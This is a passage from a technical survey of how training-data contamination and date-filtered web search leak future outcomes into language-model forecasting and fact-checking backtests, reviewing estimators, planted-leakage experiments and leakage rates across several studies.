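None of these comparisons tests whether each later item was new. A fall in score is an average, even when it has no rival explanation, and the results of He and colleagues show that a minority of already answerable items has little effect on it. A tester who saw a fall of 15 points could not tell from its size whether a fifth of the later claims were already answerable. The size of a fall also cannot show how much memory had raised the earlier scores, because score gaps alone provably cannot isolate leakage.

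## Can leakage be measured and subtracted from a score?

Zhang and Stadie proved that score gaps alone cannot isolate leakage. They also worked out what further information a tester would need to estimate how far leakage has inflated a backtest and, under stricter conditions, to correct the score. Using their methods, they detected leakage they had planted themselves and found signs of leakage in three released models. They have not yet produced a corrected score for any released model.

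### A falling score without leakage

Zhang and Stadie first tested models on outcomes that should not have been in their training data. They took 1,646 yes-or-no questions from the archive of ForecastBench. Prediction markets and forecasting sites had settled these questions between July 2024 and July 2026, and each came with the crowd's forecast from before the outcome. A model's score is the crowd's squared error minus its own, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is 0.6, the model's is 0.8 and the event happens, the model scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

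Four of five models did significantly better on the older half of their questions than on the newer half, by 0.044 to 0.061, even though every question resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. A tester who treats a falling score as a sign of leakage would have suspected leakage in GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, although the outcomes came after their training data.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017. Its cutoff was the latest, so its questions covered less than five months, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models' questions to those months, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap shrank from 0.061 to 0.008. The gaps therefore depended on how long a period the questions covered.

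Zhang and Stadie attribute them to recency. A model's knowledge is nearly up to date just after its cutoff and becomes increasingly outdated, while the crowd keeps following the news. The experiment also cannot rule out that the later questions were of a kind that suits crowds better, which would be another explanation that doesn't involve leakage.

The experiment relies on the published cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie argue that the results from the shared months support those dates, because a model with newer training data would have kept its gap. But those results only rule out training data from March 2026 onwards. GPT-5.5 has a published cutoff of 1 December 2025. If it had seen some text from January and February 2026, restricting the test to the shared months would still have closed the gap by removing the affected questions.

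### What the scores alone can establish

A backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. To separate leakage from the other two, Zhang and Stadie define the honest loss as the average squared error the model would have had if it used only legitimate information. On questions from before the cutoff, the inflation is the honest loss minus the measured loss. They assume only that leakage does not raise the average error and that there is none after the cutoff. They allow recency to change the honest loss over time in any way.

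Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. If nothing leaked, its honest loss is also 0.15 and the inflation is 0. But without leakage the model might have been certain and wrong every time, which would make its honest loss 1 and the inflation 0.85. By the theorem, any inflation from 0 to 0.85 is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. More questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range.

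The upper end is implausible in practice, but lowering it requires an assumption from outside the scores. For example, if the model without leakage would do at least as well as a forecaster who always predicts 0.5, the inflation is at most 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. That assumption can be false. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than such a forecaster on the earlier Polymarket questions in Li, Li and Cong's test.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff leave the same uncertainty. A loss of 0.15 in both periods could mean that there was no leakage, or that leakage reduced the pre-cutoff loss from 0.20 to 0.15.

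Economists had already reached a similar conclusion about forecasts of growth and share prices. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that when a model has trained on the outcome, its forecast could reflect either skill or recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that skill and undetected memory are statistically indistinguishable in a small sample of later events. They advise evaluating models only on events after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie instead want to keep the earlier questions and use outside information to interpret them.

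### How much partial recall is worth

A model need not remember an outcome fully to benefit from it. Let h be the honest forecast, o the outcome (1 or 0), and w the share of the distance from h to o that leaked information moves the forecast. The model then reports

f = (1 − w)h + wo.

Subtracting o from both sides gives f − o = (1 − w)(h − o). If b0 = (h − o)² is the honest loss on this question, the measured loss is (1 − w)²b0. The inflation is the difference between the two:

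b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0 w(2 − w).

The table applies this rule to an event that happens after an honest forecast of 0.3.

| Share extracted (w) | Forecast | Loss | Inflation | Share of the honest loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 0.368 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.490 | 100% |

Because the Brier score squares the error, moving a forecast halfway to the truth removes three quarters of the loss. On pass-or-fail tasks, such as programming problems, half extraction brings only half the possible gain.

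Remembering an outcome improves the score much less when the outcome was expected. If a model would have forecast 0.9 without leakage and the event happens, its loss would have been only 0.01, so even perfect recall can reduce the loss by only 0.01. A tester who knows that a fifth of the outcomes leaked therefore can't calculate how much the score is inflated without also knowing which outcomes leaked and how much the model relied on them.

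The rule assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth. However, the leaked text might contain confident predictions of a result that never happened. Zhang and Stadie's two estimators do not need this assumption, but if some of the leaked information is misleading, they measure only the net effect of the leakage.

### A jump at the cutoff or a clean control

The first estimator, a regression discontinuity, measures any sudden change in average loss at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should decline gradually, but a model cannot have memorized outcomes from after its training data end. If the average loss is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after it, the estimated leakage at the cutoff is 0.04. The tester has to know the cutoff date, have questions on both sides of it, and assume that nothing else changed abruptly at the same time.

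The jump measures inflation only for questions that resolved close to the cutoff. To estimate inflation over the whole earlier period, the tester must extend the post-cutoff trend backwards and assume its shape is right. The jump can also be too small, because text about an event builds up slowly and a model may have memorized few outcomes from the last month before its cutoff. In addition, some questions that resolve after the cutoff are practically settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls, so the model can legitimately predict them.

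The second estimator, difference-in-differences, compares the model with a clean control, which cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model's loss rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same questions. The control's rise of 0.02 estimates how much recency and changing difficulty would have raised the model's loss. The remaining 0.04 is leakage, so the leakage-adjusted loss for the earlier period is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. For a measure such as accuracy, where higher is better, the tester subtracts the leakage instead.

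The control may be better or worse than the model overall, because a constant difference cancels out. But the method requires that, without leakage, both scores would change by the same amount from one period to the next, which is hard to arrange. A control with a much earlier cutoff is reliably free of leakage, but its knowledge is stale in both periods, so its score hardly falls. The method would then count the model's normal decline on later events as leakage. A control whose score normally falls more than the model's would hide leakage.

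A control with no memory can also fail, as Fezzi (2026) found in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*. Fezzi asked four language models to predict which cancer trials would be completed and which would stop early, and trained a conventional statistical model on older trials for comparison. The statistical model's AUC (the probability of ranking a randomly chosen completed trial above a stopped one, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.716. But it relied on the number of patients enrolled, and for a stopped trial the registry records how many had joined before it stopped. Without that number, its AUC fell to 0.556, while the language models lost at most 0.051. Enrollment also predicted the outcome better in some periods than in others, so the control's score changed over time for a reason that affected the language models far less.

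### Why rewording a question only detects leakage

Zhang and Stadie also describe a test that needs no second model. The tester asks each question in several wordings, averages the forecasts, and checks whether the averages are related to their errors (outcome minus forecast). They are unrelated if the forecaster is well calibrated and has not seen the outcomes. A model that partly remembers the outcomes gives higher forecasts for events that happened, but not high enough, so high forecasts go with positive errors.

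If the model extracts the same share w on every question, the strength of this relation is proportional to w(1 − w). This product is 0.16 whether w is 0.2 or 0.8, although the inflation is 36% of the honest loss in the first case and 96% in the second. With perfect recall no errors remain, so the test gives zero, as it does without leakage. A positive result is therefore a sign of leakage but does not measure how much there is.

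Overconfidence pushes the result below zero, so the tester must first correct the model's probabilities using clean questions. On real questions put to Qwen3.5, the evidence of leakage was significant after one standard correction but not after another. Zhang and Stadie therefore use the test only as a supplementary check. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers another test, which uses only the probabilities a model assigns to the first fragment of its answer. This test is also meant to diagnose the bias, not to correct a score for it.

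### Planting the answers

To check the estimators against a known amount of leakage, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on about 95 million tokens (fragments of text). The text was mostly from Wikipedia, mixed with invented news articles and similar documents about forecasting questions. One copy's invented documents gave the real outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics at the same length without them. The second copy therefore gained recent background but no answers, and this background alone improved its Brier score by 0.036 compared with the original model.

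The experiment covered 988 questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026, excluding those the original model already answered confidently and correctly. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The inflation is the clean twin's loss minus the loss of the twin that had read the outcomes. It was −0.003 with no documents (consistent with zero), about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

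The partial-recall rule was less accurate than this steady rise suggests. With 64 documents, inflation was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the clean twin's error was smallest and 0.128 on the fifth where it was largest. But inflation is measured from the clean twin's error, so the twin's chance mistakes make inflation look larger where that error is largest. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions into thirds by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. From the most certain third to the least, the rule predicted inflation of 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127, but they measured 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. The model extracted less of the outcome on the least certain questions, so a correction based on the rule would be too large there.

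A tester who didn't know about the planted documents could still have found the leakage. The estimated jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the twin trained on the outcomes and 0.012 for the clean twin. At a date 120 days earlier, where nothing should change, the estimated jump was −0.014.

But the jump was about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 over the planted questions, so a tester who subtracted the whole jump would have overcorrected. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no" and the twin learned to favour that answer, lowering its probability of "yes" by about 0.09 even on questions without planted documents. This barely raised its loss before the cutoff, where fewer than a fifth of the answers were "yes", but raised it by 0.028 after the cutoff, where 35.5% were. The gap between the periods therefore grew partly because the later score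 got worse.

Leakage from real training data may be more varied and cause less of this bias. The twins are two versions of one model, and their training on the outcomes took place in a short extra round. To see whether the effect also occurs in pretraining, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from the Hubble project, which had trained models from scratch with and without planted benchmark questions. Planting one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. These were ordinary quiz questions with no dates, so the results provide no evidence about recency.

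### Results for released models

Zhang and Stadie then used the ForecastBench questions to test models with unknown leakage. For the first four rows of the table, they looked for a jump at each model's published cutoff, compared with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both of those models have January 2026 cutoffs, so they should show no jump at the dates tested. For the other rows, they compared questions from before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the clean control. A positive estimate suggests leakage. The last column gives the smallest effect the test would detect four times out of five.

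| Model | Date tested | Estimate (95% interval) | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | July 2025 | 0.020 (−0.063 to 0.074) | 0.098 |
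| Kimi-K2.6 | July 2025 | −0.016 (−0.058 to 0.010) | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2025 | −0.034 (−0.088 to 0.000) | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | July 2025 | −0.031 (−0.076 to −0.002) | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | July 2025 | 0.000 (−0.039 to 0.026) | 0.046 |

None of these estimates is significantly positive. Before the comparison with GPT-5, all five models in the lower rows had scored higher on the earlier questions, by up to 0.060, although only MiniMax-M3's gap was significant. The slightly negative estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 may mean that GPT-5's score fell too steeply for it to be a good control. The choice of control affects the results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose knowledge ends in 2021, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rises from 0.020 to 0.055. This is expected, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's knowledge was already out of date for the earlier questions, so its score should fall less on the later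 ones.

These results do not rule out leakage in the models. The planted leakage caused a jump of 0.052, which is smaller than the detectable effect in six of the nine rows. The July 2025 comparison could also miss leakage in Qwen3.5. Its developer gives the cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have learned outcomes from both periods. If leakage helped it equally in both, the estimate would be zero however large the effect was.

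Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, show how a forecasting test can miss memory that a direct question reveals. Their clean reference was a series of small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. They gave these models and seven modern ones nothing but a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2%. When the researchers always used a version too old to know the answer, the reference had an AUC of 0.48. The modern models had 0.66 to 0.83, and six of the seven were significantly better than the reference. (One old version reached about 0.6 on quarters it could not have known about, so beating 0.5 is not proof of memory.)

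They then used the models' readings of central-bank documents to estimate current growth. The typical error of models that could have seen the outcomes ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than that of the date-limited reference, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of 8.8% to 13.1%. The modern models evidently remembered something about past growth, but the test could not show whether this made their estimates more accurate.

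### One jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff

The estimate of 0.034 for GPT-5.5 may be too low, because both controls had later cutoffs and their training data could have included the same outcomes. Zhang and Stadie therefore compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes existed. These forecasts cannot contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

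Several checks support a real change at that date. The jump was 0.087 when Zhang and Stadie used questions from 60 days on either side instead of 90, and 0.061 when they used 120. The related models had made some later forecasts closer to the outcome date, which could make GPT-5.5 look worse after its cutoff. But the jump rose to 0.108 when they kept only forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead. At dates where no jump should occur, the largest estimate was 0.048 in absolute value.

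The size of the jump is less certain. The main estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 from after it. April 2026, one of the dates without a cutoff, also showed a significant jump of 0.030. Zhang and Stadie call the 0.078 a contamination footprint because it may include side effects like the ones in the twin experiment. Subtracting it from GPT-5.5's score would therefore be a mistake.

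Fezzi's comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, whose cutoff is June 2026, shows how unreliable small samples can be. If Claude were using remembered outcomes, its lead should have been largest on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs. Its lead in AUC was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on trials that ended after both cutoffs, but the later group had only 43 trials, nine of which were stopped. A difference of that size in the other direction would have looked like strong evidence of leakage. The result also doesn't show that the models lacked memory of trials. The four models in the study recalled the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of an older set of trials when given only a description of each trial's design.

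### Contaminated programming problems

Zhang and Stadie also ran their test on LiveCodeBench, where other researchers had already found signs of contamination. Their controls were models with 2025 cutoffs, after the last problem, so a sudden change in the controls' scores would point to a change in difficulty. The success rate of GPT-4o's August 2024 version dropped by 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at any of the other five dates tested. GPT-4o's result remained significant when Zhang and Stadie compared problems of the same difficulty, but Claude's narrowly did not.

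The results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2 showed no jump at their cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3 had significant jumps in April and May 2024 but not at its cutoff in July. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, because the controls did relatively better than GPT-5 on the later problems. Leakage should not produce a negative jump, so the assumption that the models would have changed in parallel without leakage must have been false.

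Even for GPT-4o, where the evidence of leakage is good, Zhang and Stadie could not turn the jump into a corrected score. They first used an older GPT-4, which was clean on every problem, as a control and estimated an inflation of 14.5 to 16.8 points. But its results rose and fell quite differently from GPT-4o's, so it was a poor match and probably exaggerated the leakage. They also extended the post-cutoff trend backwards, which gave corrections for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o ranging from −10.5 to 17.2 points, depending on the curve and period they chose. They advise testers in this position to report the jump on its own and leave the score uncorrected.

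## How does later information reach a model through search?

A model with a search tool can look up events that happened after its training data end, and by the time a researcher runs a backtest, the outcome is usually on the web. In the Norhaven example, the researcher asks in February 2026 about a council vote held in November 2025, and only a limit on the search tool keeps the model from finding the result. According to El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, most backtests set this limit with a search engine's date filter or the publication date that a page reports, but neither is reliable.

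### Old pages with new content

A date filter uses the date the search engine has recorded for a page, but the model reads the page's current version. One question in the study by El Lahib and colleagues, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter, set to the opening date, returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but whose editors had kept adding launches, up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing recent, but a list of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

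The date on the page can be wrong too. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, Google returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October.

A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. CNN's timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran runs from 1951 to 2025 and mentions no war. A model that reads it can infer the answer to a 2021 question about whether the two countries would be at war by 2024.

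Search services built for AI systems have the same problem. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model search the news independently. The researchers asked a search service about the shares of Tapestry, a fashion company, as of 21 July 2024. The service returned the price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a financial website. When they asked about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi as of 21 July 2024, it used the current Wikipedia article and reported a rating he reached in December 2024.

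Published figures can be revised without any new article. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer give the original figures. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) describes a similar case with COVID-19 hospitalisations. A retrospective Google model used corrected data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published a combined forecast from forecasters who had only the unreliable early figures. For 28 December 2024, the Google model's average error score was 49, compared with 73 for the combined forecast. That date alone accounted for 28% of the model's overall advantage.

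### Rankings shaped by later events

Search results can leak later information even if every page is old, because the search engine ranks old pages with current methods and data. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. The top result had a wrong date. The next one explained the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president. That result would be strange for a date search unless the ranking reflected the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

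A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal" limited to pages from the first half of 2022 returned a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer, in the top five results. Articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked highly in a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. Paleka and colleagues searched for "June 18" with the same limit as a comparison and got ordinary results about the date, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo.

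The researchers picked these few examples by hand, and they offer the biased ranking as a strong hypothesis. Nobody can rerun Google's 2018 ranking to see what it would have returned. If the hypothesis is right, a filter that inspects pages one at a time can't solve the problem, because each page contains no later information and only the selection reflects later events. For example, a forecaster who searched for news from Wuhan as of 2018 would learn from the selection that a virology laboratory there was worth attention.

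### How often date filters fail

To measure how common leakage is, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each question and ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with date filters, using the day the question opened as the as-of date. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). The table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each level.

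| Rating of at least one page | Google (393 questions) | DuckDuckGo (389 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more: later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more: a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more: a strong hint | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4: the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages from each search engine contained some information from after the as-of date. On Google, the share was 46% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022 but 27% for those from 2025, probably because editors had less time to update the pages. Running a backtest soon after the event should therefore reduce leakage but not eliminate it.

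The percentages in the table depend on how many pages a system reads and how accurate the rating model is. A forecaster that opens five pages per question is much less likely to find the answer than one that opens a hundred. If the rating model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of questions with no revealing page would still appear to have one. Two people rated 134 pages, and their ratings matched the model's on 76% of them, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Most mismatches were between neighbouring levels. But 134 pages are too few to rule out an error rate of one in 500, and the researchers had also used those pages to improve the model's instructions.

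### What leaking pages do to a forecast

El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of the Google pages and had it forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all later than its training cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Rated 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Rated 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
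| Rated 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did barely better than always predicting 0.5, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). With strongly leaking pages, its mean score fell to 0.108. The median was 0.014, which means that on a typical question the model gave the true outcome a probability of about 0.88. The mean was much higher because the model was confidently wrong on some questions, even with pages that supposedly contained the answer. This may be partly because the model was told that the conditions for resolving the question had not yet been met.

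The difference between 0.242 and 0.108 overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page rated 4, but Google returned no such page for most questions in the audit. They also gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of others. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts. If it misread a page as revealing the answer, it would probably misread it the same way when forecasting, so the pages it rated 4 are the ones most likely to sway it.

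The same model's results show how leakage can change a ranking. When Alur and colleagues compared models on questions from prediction markets, gpt-oss-120b had the best Brier score, 0.108, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.120. They concluded that this lead was "a mirage" after finding that 17% of gpt-oss-120b's news searches had returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

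### Fact-checking with evidence from after the claim

Fact-checking benchmarks often supply evidence with each claim, and some of that evidence may be newer than the claim. Lu and Setiawan measured how much the newer evidence helps a model on two benchmarks, AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++ (a collection of claims about numbers). They first removed pages from fact-checking sites, which might contain the verdict.

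Neither benchmark gives a reliable publication date for every page, so Lu and Setiawan had to recover the dates. For AVeriTeC, they searched web addresses and publishers' metadata and found a trustworthy date for 40% of the 5,565 pieces of evidence. Of those, 19% were newer than the claim. For another 40%, they knew only when an archive had saved a copy. That date can show that a page existed before the claim, but it can't show that the page was published afterward, because the page may be much older than the copy.

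The model Qwen3-14B then labeled each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims as supported or refuted, using up to five pieces of evidence. In one condition it received only evidence that demonstrably existed when the claim was made, and in the other the evidence had no such restriction.

| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 points |
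| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 points |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 points |

The model had no evidence for more than half the claims in the stricter condition, so the 9.0 points mostly measure the benefit of having evidence. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points as an upper limit on strict hindsight because the stricter condition also leaves out pages they could not date. The true figure may be much lower. The date rule removed 68% of the evidence the model would otherwise have read, but only about 8% of that evidence had a trustworthy date after the claim.

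On QuanTemp++, later evidence changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. Most of the benchmark's evidence is older than the claims, and for 70% of claims the model received the same five pieces with and without later evidence, so the experiment could not have shown a large effect from hindsight. The amount by which later evidence inflates a score depends on how the benchmark's creators collected the evidence.

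### Memory in place of evidence

A model may also have learned the outcome during training, in which case the search results make less difference. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan gave 2,554 AVeriTeC claims to Qwen3-14B without evidence, first in their original form and then with every name replaced by a placeholder. One claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19. The model labeled it true with certainty, but when the names were hidden, it labeled the claim false, also with certainty.

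Without names, the model called nearly everything false. The share of supported claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of refuted claims it recognised rose from 85% to 94%. Because most of the claims are false, overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. Microsoft's phi-4 showed the same pattern, recognising 28% of supported claims with names and 4% without them.

Removing names also makes a claim harder to judge, even for someone who doesn't remember the outcome. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It recognised more supported claims without names (69%) than with them (39%), the opposite of Qwen3-14B's result. They conclude that most of the drop in Qwen3-14B comes from remembered outcomes.

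GPT-2-XL is a weak control, however, because its accuracy with names was 61%, below the 68% it would get by always answering "refuted". A model that can barely judge claims has little accuracy to lose when names are hidden. A capable model that had read nothing after 2019 would still know who Kanye West is, and hiding his name would keep it from using that legitimate knowledge. Lu and Setiawan also point out that hiding names lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence about three times as much on true claims as on false ones. But its confidence in the false claims was generally low already, so it had less room to fall.

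They also trained a small classifier on the numbers that Qwen3-14B computes internally when it reads a claim and its evidence. They measured leakage as how much these numbers improved a prediction of what later happened, compared with using the evidence alone. Reducing the classifier's input from eight numbers to two cut measured leakage from 0.168 to 0.046, while macro-F1 fell only from 0.61 to 0.58. Penalising the classifier during training for encoding the outcome worked less well. The leakage measure is imperfect because 41% of the descriptions of what happened contained words that hinted at the verdict.

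This classifier hardly used the evidence, so it was no more accurate when Lu and Setiawan trained it on all the evidence than when they used only the earlier evidence. With a strong penalty on remembered outcomes, switching to the full evidence raised the share of supported claims it recognised by up to 9.7 points, compared with 1.5 points without the penalty. The results varied enough between runs that Lu and Setiawan trust only the direction of the effect. Still, a tester who swaps the evidence and sees no change in the score can't conclude that the evidence is clean, because the system may be answering from memory.

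### Saving the web in advance

The most direct remedy is to let the model search only pages saved before the as-of date. Bench to the Future, a forecasting benchmark from the company FutureSearch, works roughly this way, saving web pages for each question before the outcome is known. El Lahib and colleagues explain that when a model searches, the system ranks results with a live Google search, then drops every page not in its collection. Later updates can't get in, but the ranking still comes from today's Google. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that the benchmark's developers acknowledge this possible leak.

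Wang and colleagues avoid the live ranking by searching an archive. It holds about 20 million news pages that a web crawler captured before 1 July 2026, the as-of date of their 287 questions. It also holds 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. They rank pages by the words each shares with the query, using word statistics drawn only from the archive. Paleka and colleagues had recommended a simple ranking method like this, but warned that it may return much worse results.

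*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar archive of 18.8 million news articles and removes those dated after the as-of date before ranking the rest. It usually takes an article's date from the publisher and uses the capture date only as a fallback. If the publisher revised an article between publication and capture, the archived text could contain later information. The archive of Wang and colleagues avoids this risk. *Forecast-Dojo* ranks articles with an embedding model from 2025. That model may have learned some later associations, but it predates the events of March to June 2026 used to evaluate forecasters.

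All eight models that Wang and colleagues tested made better forecasts with this archive than without search, so search can improve forecasts without leaking outcomes. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, however, the clean pages brought almost no benefit. One likely reason is that the eight models chose their own searches, while El Lahib and colleagues gave their model more than 70 pages at once.

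*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that frozen collections of saved pages limit what a model can find, because it can't use the live web as a working forecaster would. These collections also become outdated, since newer models need questions about later events, which a collection built for earlier questions may not cover.

### Filtering the live web

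Other researchers let the model search the live web but check each result before the model reads it. In *OracleProto*, Ma and colleagues let the model write only the search query, and their software adds the date limit so the model can't change it. A second model then reads each result and discards it if it mentions anything after the as-of date or if the timing is unclear. This second model never receives the question or the answer, so it can't select evidence that favours one outcome.

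In a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, GPT 6.1 Sol found facts from after the as-of date in 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the model had cleared. Checking 1,000 results could still miss a leak rate of up to about 0.3%, so the true share may be closer to 1.7%. In four models' searches, about seven results per forecast passed the filter. If leaks were spread evenly, about 9% of forecasts would include at least one, though many leaked facts would not reveal the answer.

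Ma and colleagues also compared three conditions on the same 300 questions. They reused saved results from earlier searches so that new search results wouldn't affect the comparison. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would get about 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only | Results kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 42.8% |
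| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 | 40.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 42.6% |

Every model scored 13 to 16 points higher without the filter. That increase is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so two research groups with different filters could not compare their scores. Leakage doesn't explain the whole increase, because the filter also discards announced schedules and speculation about later events, which a forecaster could legitimately have read. In one case, it removed a page from September 2025 because it judged that date to be later than April 2026.

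Wang and colleagues, who supplement their archive with filtered web results, use a narrower rule. Their reviewing model also isn't shown the question or the answer, but it accepts a forecast or plan if the page was public before the as-of date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the same model rechecked 3,087 pages with more computation, it identified only 14 (0.5%) that it had passed even though they disclosed later information. The second check used no human labels, and a model may repeat its own mistakes even when it reasons for longer.

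Alur and colleagues instead looked for leaks after the forecasts were complete. They blocked some pages that often leaked, such as certain Wikipedia articles and share-price pages, and had a language model flag search responses that implied knowledge of later events. The model flagged 236 of 4,411 responses. People checked 502 responses and found leaks in 16 of 81 flagged ones and 9 of 421 unflagged ones. From these figures, Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of all responses leaked.

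That estimate is probably too low. It is based on a 64% detection rate, because the model caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the sample. But flagged responses made up 16% of the sample and only 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the model catches. If unflagged responses in the full set leaked at the sample's rate of 9 in 421, the total would be about 3%. This figure is rough because it depends on nine cases.

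Even so, the leaks seem to have had little effect on the system's score. Its Brier score was 0.1159 with all forecasts, 0.1161 without the flagged ones, and 0.1166 when Alur and colleagues assumed a forecast of 0.5 for every question with at least five flags. These checks can't detect the effect of leaks that the model didn't flag.

The measured rates are not directly comparable, because each group counted something different.

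| Study | Safeguard | Share with later information | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Lahib and colleagues | Search engine's date filter | 33% to 35% of pages | A model rated whole pages; people rated 134 |
| Ma and colleagues | Date limit and filter | 1.37% of results that passed | A model labelled 10,000; people checked 1,137 |
| Wang and colleagues | Date limit and filter | 0.5% of rechecked pages | The same reviewing model, with more computation |
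| Alur and colleagues | Date limit and blocked pages | About 1.65% of search responses | A model flagged responses; people checked 502 |

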